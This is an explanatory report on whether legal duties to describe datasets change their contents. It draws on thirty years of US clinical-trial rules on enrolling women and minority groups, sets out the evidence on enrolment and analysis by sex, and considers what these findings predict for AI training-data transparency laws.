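# Do disclosure mandates change the composition of datasets or only the paperwork? Evidence from clinical trials and what it predicts for AI training data

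## How could a duty to describe a dataset change what is in it?

A disclosure mandate is a legal or funding rule that requires the maker of a dataset to describe it. Rules of this kind have governed US medical research since 1993, when Congress made the inclusion of women and members of minority groups a condition of federal funding for clinical research. California and the European Union now place a related duty on AI developers, who must publish summaries of their training data. The people who write such rules usually expect the duty to describe data to improve the data itself. Medicine has more than thirty years of evidence on whether it does, but there is very little so far from the AI laws, which took effect in 2025 and 2026.

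### Trials and training data

A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers. Drug developers usually run trials in phases, which ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, defines in *Study Phase*. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 80 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to 100 to 300 people to see whether it works, and in phase 3 they compare it with common treatments in 1,000 to 3,000 people. (The FDA puts the lower end of phase 3 at 300.) In phase 4, they monitor the drug after it goes on sale.

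The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research, much of it at universities. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, based on pivotal trials, which are usually phase 3 studies. Companies sponsor most pivotal trials themselves (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026, *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*), so a condition on NIH grants does not apply to most of the trials the FDA relies on to approve drugs.

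Training data are the text, images or records an AI model learns from. A computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, example by example, until the model predicts the examples well. Developers gather the material from web pages, books and licensed collections, and some of it is synthetic, meaning another program generated it.

A dataset's composition is who or what it contains, and in what proportions. In a clinical trial, this includes the patients' sex, age and race. In AI training data, it may be the mix of languages, the share of medical records from one hospital, or the faces in a set of photographs.

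### From rule to result

A disclosure mandate does good beyond the paperwork only if three things happen in order. First, the maker of the data produces the document. The document then leads somebody to change the composition of a dataset, either the one it describes or the next one. Finally, the new composition changes what doctors know or, for AI, downstream behaviour, meaning what a trained model does in use, including its error rates for different groups.

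Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Every sponsor could file a perfect table of participants by sex, raising the reporting rate (the share of trials with a published description) to 100 percent, and still recruit exactly as before. Composition can also change for reasons unrelated to disclosure. *Improving Representation in Clinical Trials and Research* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that drugs for conditions that mostly affect women, such as osteoporosis, may be driving women's participation. If companies test more of those drugs, the overall share of women rises even if no trial changes its recruiting. Comparing totals before and after a rule cannot separate that increase from the rule's effect.

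The same committee describes a case where a trial's composition clearly limited what could be learned from it. The drug company Gilead sought approval for its HIV drug Descovy as a preventive, based on a phase 3 trial that enrolled only cisgender men and transgender women. The approved label excludes people at risk through receptive vaginal sex, because nobody had evaluated the drug's effectiveness for them. But including the right people is not always enough, because a trial can enrol many women and still not show doctors how the drug affects them if nobody analyses the results by sex. Zaaijer and Groen recount how the FDA lowered the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women roughly two decades after approval. The difference in next-morning impairment became evident only when analysts separated the data by sex.

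### Three routes from the document to the data

The step from describing a dataset to changing its contents is the least obvious, but it might happen in at least three ways.

A duty to describe a dataset could change its contents because readers may use the description to reward or punish the maker. The standard example is Los Angeles County, which since 1998 has made restaurant managers post the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) reports that early research found revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. For a trial, the readers might be doctors, patients, journal editors or insurers. For training data, they might be business customers, journalists, or authors looking for their own books.

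The maker may also notice a gap while measuring. When US law forced chief executives to sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some said they had faced the total for the first time. Fung and colleagues add that managers who already wanted a change can use a new reporting duty to argue for it inside the company. This can happen without any outside reader, but only if the maker has to count something, and a vague enough description requires no counting.

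Finally, a regulator may use the document to refuse approval or impose a fine. A milder use is to decide where to investigate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a clear view of a developer's conduct helps government target its limited enforcement resources. The strength of this effect depends on what the law lets the regulator object to. If the law requires only a description, the regulator can punish a missing one but cannot object to a lopsided dataset that is described accurately.

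### Does disclosure work?

Fung and colleagues think that disclosure rules sometimes change what makers do, and they try to say when. They describe an "action cycle" in which the maker publishes information, users change what they do in response, and the maker notices and changes too. In their terms, a policy has effects if behaviour changes, but it is effective only if behaviour changes in the direction that lawmakers wanted. They argue that people use information in their decisions when it has value for their own goals, arrives in a usable form when they are choosing, and makes sense to them. The maker must also be able to see how users react and must care about it.

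They then used the published evaluations to rate eight US policies. They rated corporate financial reporting, the Los Angeles grades and mortgage lending disclosure highly effective; nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and workplace chemical notices moderately effective; and reports on heart-surgery safety and advance notice of plant closures ineffective. Plant-closure notices fail because they come too late. Employers must give sixty days' notice, but they have made the decision long before then. A description of a finished trial also comes too late to change that trial, and can influence only the next one.

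The ratings fit the theory well, but there were only eight cases, and the same team scored both the ingredients and the outcomes. The successful mandates also had support that a mandate for datasets may lack. Public inspectors, not restaurateurs, assign the hygiene grades. Banks pay little attention to their lending data day to day, but become very sensitive to them when they want to merge, because they must then satisfy a separate law on lending to their communities. The pressure on banks therefore seems to come more from regulators than from people who read the data.

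Their account also covers disclosers who respond in the wrong way. Some companies reported "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it. Hospitals that must publish death rates may avoid the sickest patients, a harmful change in the composition of those they treat.

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) are much more pessimistic. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they collected several hundred disclosure statutes from three states, surveyed the research on whether disclosure mandates work, and concluded that the mandates chronically fail. They argue that a mandate succeeds only if an implausibly long series of steps goes right. Lawmakers must choose the right information and define it clearly, makers must interpret the duty, assemble the data and present them honestly, and readers must find, understand and act on the result. Makers who would rather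 not comply can present the facts in a flattering light, obey the letter of the rule but not its spirit, or ignore it. In one European study, for example, 40 percent of drug leaflets gave no indication of how likely any side effect was, although the law required leaflets to cover side effects. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

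They argue that a disclosure law does harm partly by letting legislators feel they have dealt with a problem, so stronger rules never come. The same worry applies to datasets, because a duty to report who was in a trial is much easier to pass than a duty to recruit differently.

Other parts of the case apply less well to datasets. It is aimed at the standard notice that the law requires a seller, doctor or lender to give an individual who must then choose, and most of the evidence concerns whether that individual reads and understands it. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply in a law journal, separates disclosures that help people choose among existing options (static aims) from those meant to push makers to offer something better (dynamic aims), and argues that the two need different tests. Changing a dataset is a dynamic aim. A sponsor can worry about how the FDA will judge a trial's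 demographic table even if no patient reads it. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a reviewer objects more broadly that the two professors overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider dispute the idea that disclosure mandates let a few expert readers discipline makers on everyone's behalf. They say that experts would get the information anyway and that watchdog groups often rely on their own tests. This is plausible for consumer products such as toasters but much less so for datasets, because outsiders cannot work out who took part in a trial unless the sponsor publishes the numbers.

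Training data are harder still, because outsiders can hardly check the description even after it is published. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model may have learned from a document without ever reproducing it, so questioning the finished model reveals little about its training data. They attribute the weakness of current AI rules to three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's goal and what it requires. For example, California's AB 2013 makes developers state whether their datasets include personal information, which does not tell any particular person whether the data include hers. The enforcement gap is between the duty to disclose and any means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate. Both of these gaps concern the link from rule to document. The third, the impact gap between disclosed information and changes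 in what developers do, corresponds to the link from document to composition.

### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers have written disclosure mandates of very different strength, and the differences decide which routes are open.

A reporting rule requires a description of a dataset after it is made but sets no standard for its contents. Under AB 2013, for example, a developer who posts an accurate summary has complied, whatever the summary shows. Any change to the data therefore depends on how readers respond and on the developer's own conscience.

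A planning rule requires people to state a goal for a dataset's composition before they collect the data. The US Congress passed one in 2022, under which sponsors of late-stage drug trials are to submit enrolment goals to the FDA. Sponsors have to think about composition while they can still change it, and readers can later compare the goal with the result. There need not be a penalty for missing the goal.

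An inclusion rule makes the presence of certain groups a condition of funding or approval. Under the 1993 law on NIH research, for example, an official can, at least in principle, refuse a grant to a study that leaves those groups out.

A study requirement obliges a company, or gives it a financial incentive, to carry out a study in a named group. Congress has done both for children, by ordering companies to test certain drugs in them and by granting extra months of market exclusivity to companies that carry out studies the FDA requests. The resulting report describes a study that might otherwise not exist, so the rule's effect hardly depends on whether anyone reads it.

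### Representative of whom?

Representativeness is how closely a dataset's composition matches a stated reference population, such as the patients who have the disease. Trial researchers commonly measure it with the participation-to-prevalence ratio, which *Reporting of Study Participant Demographic Characteristics and Demographic Representation*, a study of cancer drug trials, credits to Poon and colleagues:

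ratio = (group's share of trial participants) ÷ (group's share of patients with the disease)

Suppose women are 50 percent of the patients with some disease and 36 percent of the participants in a trial. The ratio of their share of participants to their share of patients is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. A ratio of 1 means the shares match, and by convention anything from 0.8 to 1.2 counts as adequate, so this trial under-represents women. Men, at 64 percent of participants, have a ratio of 1.28. If the trial has 1,000 places, the sponsor needs 400 women instead of 360 to reach 0.8, and 500 to reach 1.

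The answer depends heavily on what goes underneath the line. Women are about 50.5 percent of the US population, and it is tempting to use that figure for every disease. Zaaijer and Groen give women's share of patients disease by disease, which allows both calculations:

| Condition | Women among participants | Women among patients | Ratio, against patients | Ratio, against census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
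| Complicated urinary tract infection | 50% | 76% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Plaque psoriasis | 30.2% | 53.8% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 80% | 71% | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Osteoporosis | 100% | 82% | 1.22 | 1.98 |

The share of women in the urinary infection trials is close to their share of the census population but well below their share of people who get the infection. The same trials can therefore look representative or unrepresentative depending on the comparison group. The National Academies committee considers it ideal for enrollment to match disease burden, so it doubts that 50 percent is the right threshold for women.

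The patient share is the better denominator, but it is an estimate. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* took it from claims to Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, and so counted only people who had coverage and a diagnosis. Zaaijer and Groen warn that the recorded share of women may be too high where women see doctors more often than men, and too low where doctors learned to recognise a disease from its symptoms in men. Researchers also have to decide which country's patients to count. A 2010 US government report, cited by the National Academies committee, found that more than half of the participants and sites in trials behind approved drugs were outside the United States.

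The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the group's share of patients, so the larger that share, the less over-represented the group can look. Both osteoporosis trials enrolled only women, yet women's ratio is 1.22, barely outside the adequate range. Men, who are 18 percent of patients, have a ratio of zero. A good ratio also doesn't guarantee enough people to learn from. If a group makes up 5 percent of patients, a 300-person trial with a ratio of 1 includes 15 of them, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in how they respond.

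Researchers can compare a trial's participants with the patients who have the disease, but a text dataset has no equivalent reference group. A developer could compare the dataset's mix of languages with that of the world's speakers, the people who write online, or the model's expected customers, and would get a different ratio each time.

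## What did the trial rules of the past three decades require?

Since 1993, Congress and the FDA have adopted eight measures that concern who takes part in clinical trials. Nearly all require a document. Two give officials grounds to stop a study because of whom it leaves out, and none lets anyone reject a finished dataset solely because of who is in it.

### The condition on NIH grants

The NIH Revitalization Act became law in June 1993. Its text, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994), requires the NIH director to ensure that women are subjects in "each project" of clinical research the agency conducts or supports. The act words the requirement for minority groups more loosely, as inclusion "in such research". From fiscal year 1995, the director may not approve a proposal unless it specifies how the research will comply.

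The Act allows researchers to leave a group out if including it would be inappropriate for the subjects' health or for the purpose of the research, or in other circumstances that the director designates. They may also leave a group out of a trial if substantial data already show that the treatment affects its members no differently. They cannot use cost as a reason to exclude a group from a clinical trial. In other kinds of study, they can do so only if comparable data on the group have been or will be obtained from another source.

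NIH's guide for applicants, *Inclusion of Women and Minorities as Participants in Research Involving Human Subjects*, explains how the policy works. Applicants describe the planned mix of participants and justify any exclusion. Outside reviewers rate the plan "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and an unacceptable rating blocks funding until the applicant fixes the plan. Once the study is running, researchers report their participants' sex, race and ethnicity every year. The policy sets no penalty for a study that enrols fewer women than planned.

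This makes the Act an inclusion rule, the strongest of the general rules in this section, but NIH enforces it mainly by judging a plan.

The Act also demands that trials allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment works differently in women or minority groups. The phrase sounds stricter than it is. NIH's *Revision* (2025) of its inclusion policy defines a valid analysis as an unbiased one, meaning that on average it gives the right answer. It need not have much statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The duty applies only to large phase 3 trials, and what it requires depends on earlier evidence:

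- If earlier studies strongly suggest that, say, men and women respond differently, researchers must design the trial to answer the question separately for each, with enough people of both sexes.
- If earlier studies strongly suggest no difference, researchers need not select participants by sex or race.
- If the evidence is unclear, which is probably the usual case, the trial must include enough women and minority participants for a valid analysis, but it need not have high power.

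The last of these is a large concession, because a trial can satisfy the policy and still be too small to detect most real sex differences. In a trial with N participants, half of them women and half of each sex on the drug, the estimate of the drug's average effect has a variance of 4σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The estimates for women and for men each rest on half as many people, so each has a variance of 8σ²/N. The variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two, 16σ²/N, which is four times that of the average effect. If 1,000 people are just enough to show that the drug works, researchers would need 4,000 to detect a sex difference as large as the drug's average effect, and 16,000 to detect a difference half that size.

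### The FDA's guideline and its binding rules

Companies that pay for their own trials fall outside the 1993 Act, so the FDA's rules matter more for new drugs. In 1977 the agency advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of the earliest trials, except for life-threatening diseases. This included even single women and women using contraception. The FDA withdrew that advice in a July 1993 guideline and asked companies to study both sexes and analyse the results by sex, but the guideline was not binding. The FDA conceded at the time that lifting its own restriction would not by itself make companies or ethics boards lift theirs.

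The FDA's 1998 demographic rule is binding. A company applying to sell a new drug must break down its safety and effectiveness data by sex, age and race, and while trials are running it must report each year how many people from each group have enrolled. The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks the breakdown. But the rule requires only reporting, so a company does not have to enrol any particular number of people from any group or run an extra study.

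Under a narrower rule from 2000, the FDA can halt an early trial of a drug for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes if the trial excludes patients merely because the drug might harm their fertility or a future child. This is the only FDA measure of the eight that lets the agency object to the make-up of a trial itself. A company that recruits few women for any other reason does not break the rule.

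### Publishing the results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made the reporting public. Regardless of who funds the trial, the act covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, except phase 1 drug trials. The sponsor must register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and must generally post results within a year of the primary completion date, which is roughly when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome.

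The Final Rule, the regulation that fills in the details, took effect in January 2017. It requires a table of participants' age and sex, and of their race and ethnicity if the researchers collected that information. A sponsor that did not collect data on race can report that it did not. The FDA can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, and NIH can withhold grant money. These penalties, the heaviest in the series, are for missing or false reports. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

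In the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, Congress required the FDA itself to report on how far different groups took part in the trials behind new products, and then to publish a plan for improvement. The plan came out in 2014 with 27 action items. The most visible result is Drug Trials Snapshots, a series of web pages that describe, for each new drug approved since 2015, who took part in the trials and whether the results differed by sex, race or age. The FDA builds the Snapshots from data that companies have already submitted, so companies don't have to submit anything new.

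The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 connected the two sets of rules. NIH's *Amendment* (2017) to its inclusion policy requires researchers running phase 3 trials that also fall under the 2007 law to post their analyses by sex and by race or ethnicity on ClinicalTrials.gov. Until then, they could do the required analyses without making the results public. The Cures Act also reduced oversight slightly by having NIH's advisory councils report on compliance every three years instead of every two.

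### Goals before enrolment

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), part of the December 2022 omnibus spending law, introduced the only true planning requirement. Companies must send the FDA a "diversity action plan" for each phase 3 or other pivotal trial. According to *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the plan's enrolment goals must cover age group, sex, race and ethnicity. The company must also explain its goals and how it will meet them.

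The FDA's draft guidance of June 2024 generally limited diversity action plans to ten pages, excluding references, according to *Diversity Action Plans Should Be Brief And Waiver Requests Filed Early* in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. The FDA may waive the requirement to submit a plan in some cases, and FDORA sets no penalty for missing a goal.

### What each rule lets a regulator refuse

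| Measure | Whom it binds | What it demands | Consequence of failure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Revitalization Act, 1993 | Researchers with NIH funding | A plan to include women and minority groups; yearly counts; analysis by group in phase 3 | No grant without an acceptable plan; no set penalty for falling short of it | Inclusion rule |
| FDA guideline, 1993 | Nobody | Both sexes in trials, analysis by sex | None | Recommendation |
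| FDA demographic rule, 1998 | Companies applying to sell a new drug | Results by sex, age and race; yearly counts | FDA can refuse to accept the application | Reporting rule |
| FDA clinical hold rule, 2000 | Companies testing drugs for life-threatening diseases | No exclusion merely because of reproductive risk | FDA can halt the trial | Narrow inclusion rule |
| FDA Amendments Act, 2007, and Final Rule, 2017 | Sponsors of most trials after phase 1 | Registration and results on ClinicalTrials.gov | Fines; loss of NIH money | Reporting rule |
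| Safety and Innovation Act, 2012 | The FDA | A report and an action plan | None specified | Reporting rule |
| 21st Century Cures Act, 2016 | Researchers running NIH-funded phase 3 trials | Analyses by sex and race on ClinicalTrials.gov | Loss of NIH money | Reporting rule |
| FDORA, 2022 | Sponsors of phase 3 and pivotal trials, once final guidance exists | Enrolment goals and a plan to meet them | No penalty for missing a goal | Planning rule |

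Suppose a company tests a drug for a disease that affects men and women equally, and recruits 950 men and 50 women. If it breaks down the results by sex in its application and posts them on ClinicalTrials.gov on time, it has complied with every FDA rule in the table that is now in force, unless it barred women from an early trial for a deadly disease because of reproductive risk. The reporting rules only make the gap easier to see. The FDA could still decide that the evidence does not support use in women, much as it limited the label for Descovy, but that power comes from its general duty to judge whether a drug is safe and effective.

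An NIH grant holder is in a somewhat different position, because reviewers would probably have rejected a plan for 5 percent women. But if the plan promised half women and the trial recruited 5 percent, the yearly report would show the shortfall and the policy would not prescribe a response. Drug laws for children work differently and are covered in a later section.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

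FDORA's planning rule has never applied to any trial, because it covers only trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, and the FDA has published only a draft. Guidance is normally not binding, but Congress left the form of the plans to be specified in this guidance. The Federal Register notice for FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) therefore stated that the final version would be binding on that point.

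The FDA issued its draft guidance on diversity action plans six months late, and the final version was due around June 2025. DiAngelo (2025) reported in *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order* that the draft had disappeared from the FDA's guidance database by 23 January 2025, three days after President Trump took office. DiAngelo linked the removal to an executive order against diversity programmes. The FDA did not formally withdraw the draft, whose landing page stayed up at first.

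The FDA soon took that page down too. On 29 January the government's personnel office told all agencies to take down material that promoted "gender ideology", and the FDA and other health agencies removed many pages without notice. Doctors for America (2025), a non-profit group of doctors, sued to have pages restored, including the one on diversity action plans. On 11 February, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the agencies to restore the pages (*Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, 2025), and BioPharma Dive soon reported that they had returned.

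In July the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the personnel office's memo and ordered the agencies to restore the 29 January versions. The government did not appeal before the deadline and filed its last compliance report in December 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*.

The ruling concerned how the agencies removed web pages and does not oblige the FDA to finish the guidance. In August 2026 the FDA page still labelled the document a draft, under a notice in which the administration rejects the page's contents and reserves the right to change or remove it, subject to the court's order. Even if the FDA had published a final version then, the 180 days would have run into February 2027. The statute has not been repealed, so a later administration could revive the requirement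 by finishing the guidance.

The FDA has kept its voluntary advice but reworded it. Its final guidance from December 2025, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), recommends ways to recruit a representative population. The law firm Gibson Dunn compared it with the 2020 version in its *DEI Task Force Update* (2025) and found that the FDA had deleted express references to "diversity" but kept similar substance, including the encouragement to recruit women and under-represented racial groups. The FDA also reissued a draft guidance on sex differences, which will replace the July 1993 guideline once final, according to Eglovitch's *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* (2026). The 1993 guideline was therefore still in place at the start of 2026.

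NIH has kept its inclusion rule. *Reminder About Inclusion of Participants in Clinical Research* (NIH, May 2025) states that applicants must still submit inclusion plans. A revised policy, which NIH (2025) described as "substantially unchanged", took effect on 16 August 2025 and mainly replaces "sex/gender" with "sex".

Internal instructions to NIH staff from December 2025 are harder to reconcile with the 1993 Act. According to Gibson Dunn, they allow research to "focus on or include specific populations", including racial minorities, if there is a scientific justification, such as a disease being more common in a group or a lack of data on that group. The Act requires applicants to justify leaving a group out. Staff instructions cannot override a statute, but an applicant who reads both might reasonably conclude that including a minority group must now be justified too.

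## Did the 1993 law bring more women into trials, and were their results analysed?

NIH has published totals for the people in its studies since fiscal year 1994. Nuzzo collected the figures for 1995 to 2025 in *Sex of Participants in NIH-Funded Research*. Women outnumbered men in every year with a published total except 2017, when they were 47.2 percent of participants. On average, 58 percent of participants were women, 40 percent were men and 2 percent were of unknown sex. Nuzzo uses the series to argue that medical research does not neglect women, but the figures are NIH's own. In fiscal year 2025, 57.8 percent of about 11 million participants were female, 35.3 percent were male and 7.0 percent were of unknown sex (NIH, 2026).

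The series starts high and stays high, so it shows no rise that the law could explain, but it has no figure from before the law. It also covers much more than trials. Only about 720,000 of the 11 million people in the 2025 total, or 6.5 percent, were in phase 3 trials. Many of the others were in observational studies and surveys, some of them very large.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2000 that NIH had made good progress in enrolling women, but less in making sure that trials could compare the sexes. GAO's 2015 audit, *National Institutes of Health*, found that women made up 57 percent of participants in fiscal year 2014. But GAO warned that this agency-wide figure might hide shortfalls in particular fields. NIH did not routinely look at enrolment by disease, so it could not tell whether heart studies, for example, included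 enough women.

### How one large trial moves the total

Suppose NIH funds three trials. One tests a breast cancer treatment in 6,000 women. The other two test heart drugs in 1,000 people each, only 20 percent of them women.

| Trial | Participants | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 6,000 | 6,000 | 100% |
| Heart drug A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Heart drug B | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
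| All three | 8,000 | 6,400 | 80% |

Women make up 80 percent of the total, yet they are badly under-represented in both trials that could have included either sex. If NIH replaced the heart trials with men-only trials, women would still make up 75 percent of the total.

The *Triennial Report* of the National Cancer Institute, the part of NIH that funds cancer research, covers 2022 to 2024. Women were 60.7 percent of all the institute's participants in 2024, but 51.7 percent when single-sex studies were excluded. In 2022 the corresponding figures were 58.7 percent and 48.4 percent. In phase 3 trials women were 81.1 percent of participants in 2024. The institute attributes this high share partly to one women-only trial of breast cancer screening, which supplied between 20 and 25 percent of phase 3 enrolment each year. Without that trial, women would still have been about three-quarters of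 the 2024 phase 3 total, because the institute funds far more women-only trials than men-only ones.

One study can distort a total in other ways too. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2025) reports that men fell from 40.4 percent of its participants in 2022 to 25.1 percent in 2023, even though the number of men more than tripled. The share fell because the institute had begun counting a very large study of digital mental health tools, in which the sex of about 543,000 participants was unknown. NIH's yearly figures are also cumulative, so participants are counted again every year until their study ends.

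NIH has since made its figures easier to read. In 2019, after GAO's recommendation, it published enrolment by disease. The current version (described in NIH 2026) lets users leave out single-sex studies and gives the share of women in the median project. In asthma research, women and girls are 54 percent of all participants but 59 percent in the median project, so the total understates their share in a typical project.

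### Counting disease by disease

Researchers outside NIH have used trials from every kind of sponsor to compare women's share of participants with their share of patients. For *Quantifying Sex Bias in Clinical Studies at Scale With Automated Data Extraction*, Feldman, Ammar and colleagues (2019) wrote software that finds the numbers of men and women in the tables of scientific papers. They applied it to 43,135 papers and added 13,165 records from ClinicalTrials.gov. For each of 11 disease groups, they subtracted women's share of patients worldwide from women's share of participants.

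The trend depends on whether papers or participants are weighted equally. When Feldman and colleagues gave every paper equal weight, women fell short by between 10 and 15 points in every period up to 2018, with no improvement. When they gave every participant equal weight, the shortfall shrank from 11 points (uncertainty range 5 to 16) in papers published up to 1993 to 5 points (2 to 9) in 2014–2018, though the two ranges overlap.

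The count by paper is probably the better guide to how researchers recruit. The average paper in the sample had about 18,000 participants, far too many for an ordinary trial, so the participant count must depend heavily on a few huge population studies. Those studies tend to include women without anyone setting out to recruit them. Among papers on heart disease, women were 37 percent of participants in the average paper but 49 percent of all participants. In the ClinicalTrials.gov records, where the average study had fewer than 1,000 people, women's share of all participants in heart studies was no higher than their share in the average study (39 percent against 41 percent).

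In *Analysis of Female Enrollment and Participant Sex by Burden of Disease*, Steinberg, Turner and colleagues (2021) studied only trials, using 20,020 US trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. They measured need by the years of healthy life each sex loses to a disease through illness or early death, instead of by the number of patients. Women's share of participants in the median trial ranged from 41.1 percent in 2002 to 60.0 percent in 2018, and was about half over the whole period.

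The table shows the registry figures from Feldman and colleagues and from Steinberg and colleagues, along with the pivotal trials that Zaaijer and Groen studied.

| Field | Registry records, 1999–2018: women in the average trial (among patients) | US trials, 2000–2020: women in trials (share of disease burden) | Pivotal trials for drugs approved 2015–2023: trials with too few women |
|---|---|---|---|
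| Heart and circulation | 41% (51%) | 41.4% (within 2 points) | 8 of 11 |
| Cancer | 41% (51%) | 42.9% (46.5%) | 1 of 12 |
| Kidney | 42% (57%) | 41.7% (45.2%) | – |
| HIV/AIDS | 27% (50%) | – | – |
| Neurology | 52% (59%) | 52.7% (56.1%) | 7 of 30 |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 70% (56%) | 58.2% (46.9%) | – |

Women are most consistently underrepresented in kidney trials. In heart disease trials, 41 percent of participants are women. That is below their share of patients, which is about half, but looks roughly in line with their share of the healthy years lost to the disease, because men tend to fall ill and die of it younger. A doctor treating a 75-year-old woman would probably prefer the comparison with patients. Cancer trials look unbalanced in the two registry studies but not among pivotal trials, though Zaaijer and Groen had only 12 trials for cancers that affect both sexes.

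Men are under-represented too. Steinberg and colleagues found the largest gap in trials on muscles, bones and injuries, where women are 58.2 percent of participants but bear only 46.9 percent of the burden.

Newer work agrees that trials now seldom exclude women, and that the remaining gap is mostly in their share of participants. Kaplan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sex Distribution of Clinical Trial Participants*, checked 27,218 phase 3 trials registered since 2000. Among those for conditions that affect both sexes, 95.3 percent enrolled both, 3.4 percent only women and 1.2 percent only men. Kaplan and colleagues could not see how many of each sex took part, so a trial of men and one woman would count as including both.

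Zaaijer and Groen compared 191 groups of participants with patient numbers and found that 43.5 percent matched, 33.5 percent had too few women and 23 percent had too few men. They found no trend over nine years, but nine yearly points are too few to rule one out. *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* found 41.0 percent women among 1.4 million participants in 1,079 trials, about the same as in the older heart figures above. *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* reports that women averaged 51 percent of participants in the trials behind FDA approvals from 2014 to 2019, but stayed near 40 percent in trials for cancer and for heart, blood, kidney and endocrine disorders.

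These averages don't show how industry trials do in general. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA wrote that trials of medical products have historically included fewer females than males, citing Sosinsky and colleagues (2022).

### Did the law cause any of this?

It is very hard to tell whether the law brought more women into trials. The Act passed a month before the FDA withdrew its 1977 advice against enrolling women who could become pregnant. Women's health advocates had been pressing for change, and NIH had already opened an Office of Research on Women's Health in 1990. All of these could have raised enrolment, and there is no group of trials unaffected by them to compare with NIH's.

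The closest thing to a comparison comes from Steinberg and colleagues, who sorted trials by funder. The Act does not bind companies, so if it had a large and lasting effect, government-funded trials should have a larger share of women than industry trials. But women were 46.7 percent of participants in the median government-funded trial, 49.6 percent in the median industry trial and 50.0 percent in the median academic one. The differences disappeared after adjustment for disease and trial design. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, since "government" here includes agencies other than NIH, and companies and universities may have copied NIH's practice.

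The timing also offers little evidence that the law brought more women into trials. *Do Female Researchers Increase Female Enrollment in Clinical Trials?* (Gupta, 2022) cites a review of trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 1994 to 1999, which found no improvement in the balance between the sexes. Many of those trials probably began before NIH started refusing grants, so the review may have been too early to detect an effect. In Gupta's own data, women's share of participants rose from 40 percent in 2003 to 50 percent in 2018. The Act could still have contributed to a rise that starts a decade later, but many other things changed in that decade.

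Gupta, an economist, tested one of them by comparing trials on the same disease in the same year, using a set of 56,915 trials. He found that women's share of participants was about 5 percentage points higher in trials run only by women than in trials run only by men. Women leading trials were less likely to exclude pregnant women automatically, and they hired more female staff, who may recruit women more easily. Women who choose to lead trials may also differ from men in other ways that affect who enrols, so the leader's sex may not account for the whole difference. Even if it does, it explains little of the trend. The share of women among lead researchers rose by 10 points from 2005 to 2018, which would add only about half a point (10 percent of 5) to women's share of participants.

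Michelman and Msall (2022), in *Sex, Drugs, and R&D*, isolate the effect of the older restriction, the FDA's 1977 advice. They argue that a company developing a drug mainly for women learned less from an early trial run on men. It then had to pay for more early trials or risk an expensive late one, which made such drugs less attractive to develop. To test this, they compared patents for drugs with patents for other biomedical inventions, which did not have to go through drug trials. They estimate that the advice opened a 14 percent gap between drug innovation for women and for men.

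That evidence is better than any we have for the 1993 Act because it includes a comparison group. However, it concerns patents rather than enrolment, and a rule that kept women out rather than one that required their inclusion. Still, if companies followed the FDA's advice closely enough to change what they invented, ending that advice may well have brought women into trials even without the Act.

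### Did researchers analyse the results by sex?

The 1993 NIH law mostly did not bring more women into trials or get their results analysed. Geller and colleagues have checked this three times by reading federally funded randomised trials in leading medical journals. In the 2006 round, women averaged 37 percent of participants in the 46 trials that enrolled both sexes, and 24 percent in the drug trials among them. *Time for gender mainstreaming in editorial policies* cites these figures as a sign that the law had not ensured women's participation. Of the 46 trials, 87 percent neither reported any outcome by sex nor adjusted for it. In the 2011 round, 75 percent reported no outcome by sex.

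The third round, Geller and colleagues (2018), covered 142 studies, of which 107 enrolled both sexes. Women made up 46 percent of participants in the median trial. Only 28 of the 107 studies (26 percent) reported an outcome by sex or included sex in the statistical analysis. For race or ethnicity, 19 of the 142 (13.4 percent) did so. Geller and colleagues found no statistically significant change from the earlier rounds in enrolment, analysis or reporting, and suggested that journals were more likely to enforce compliance.

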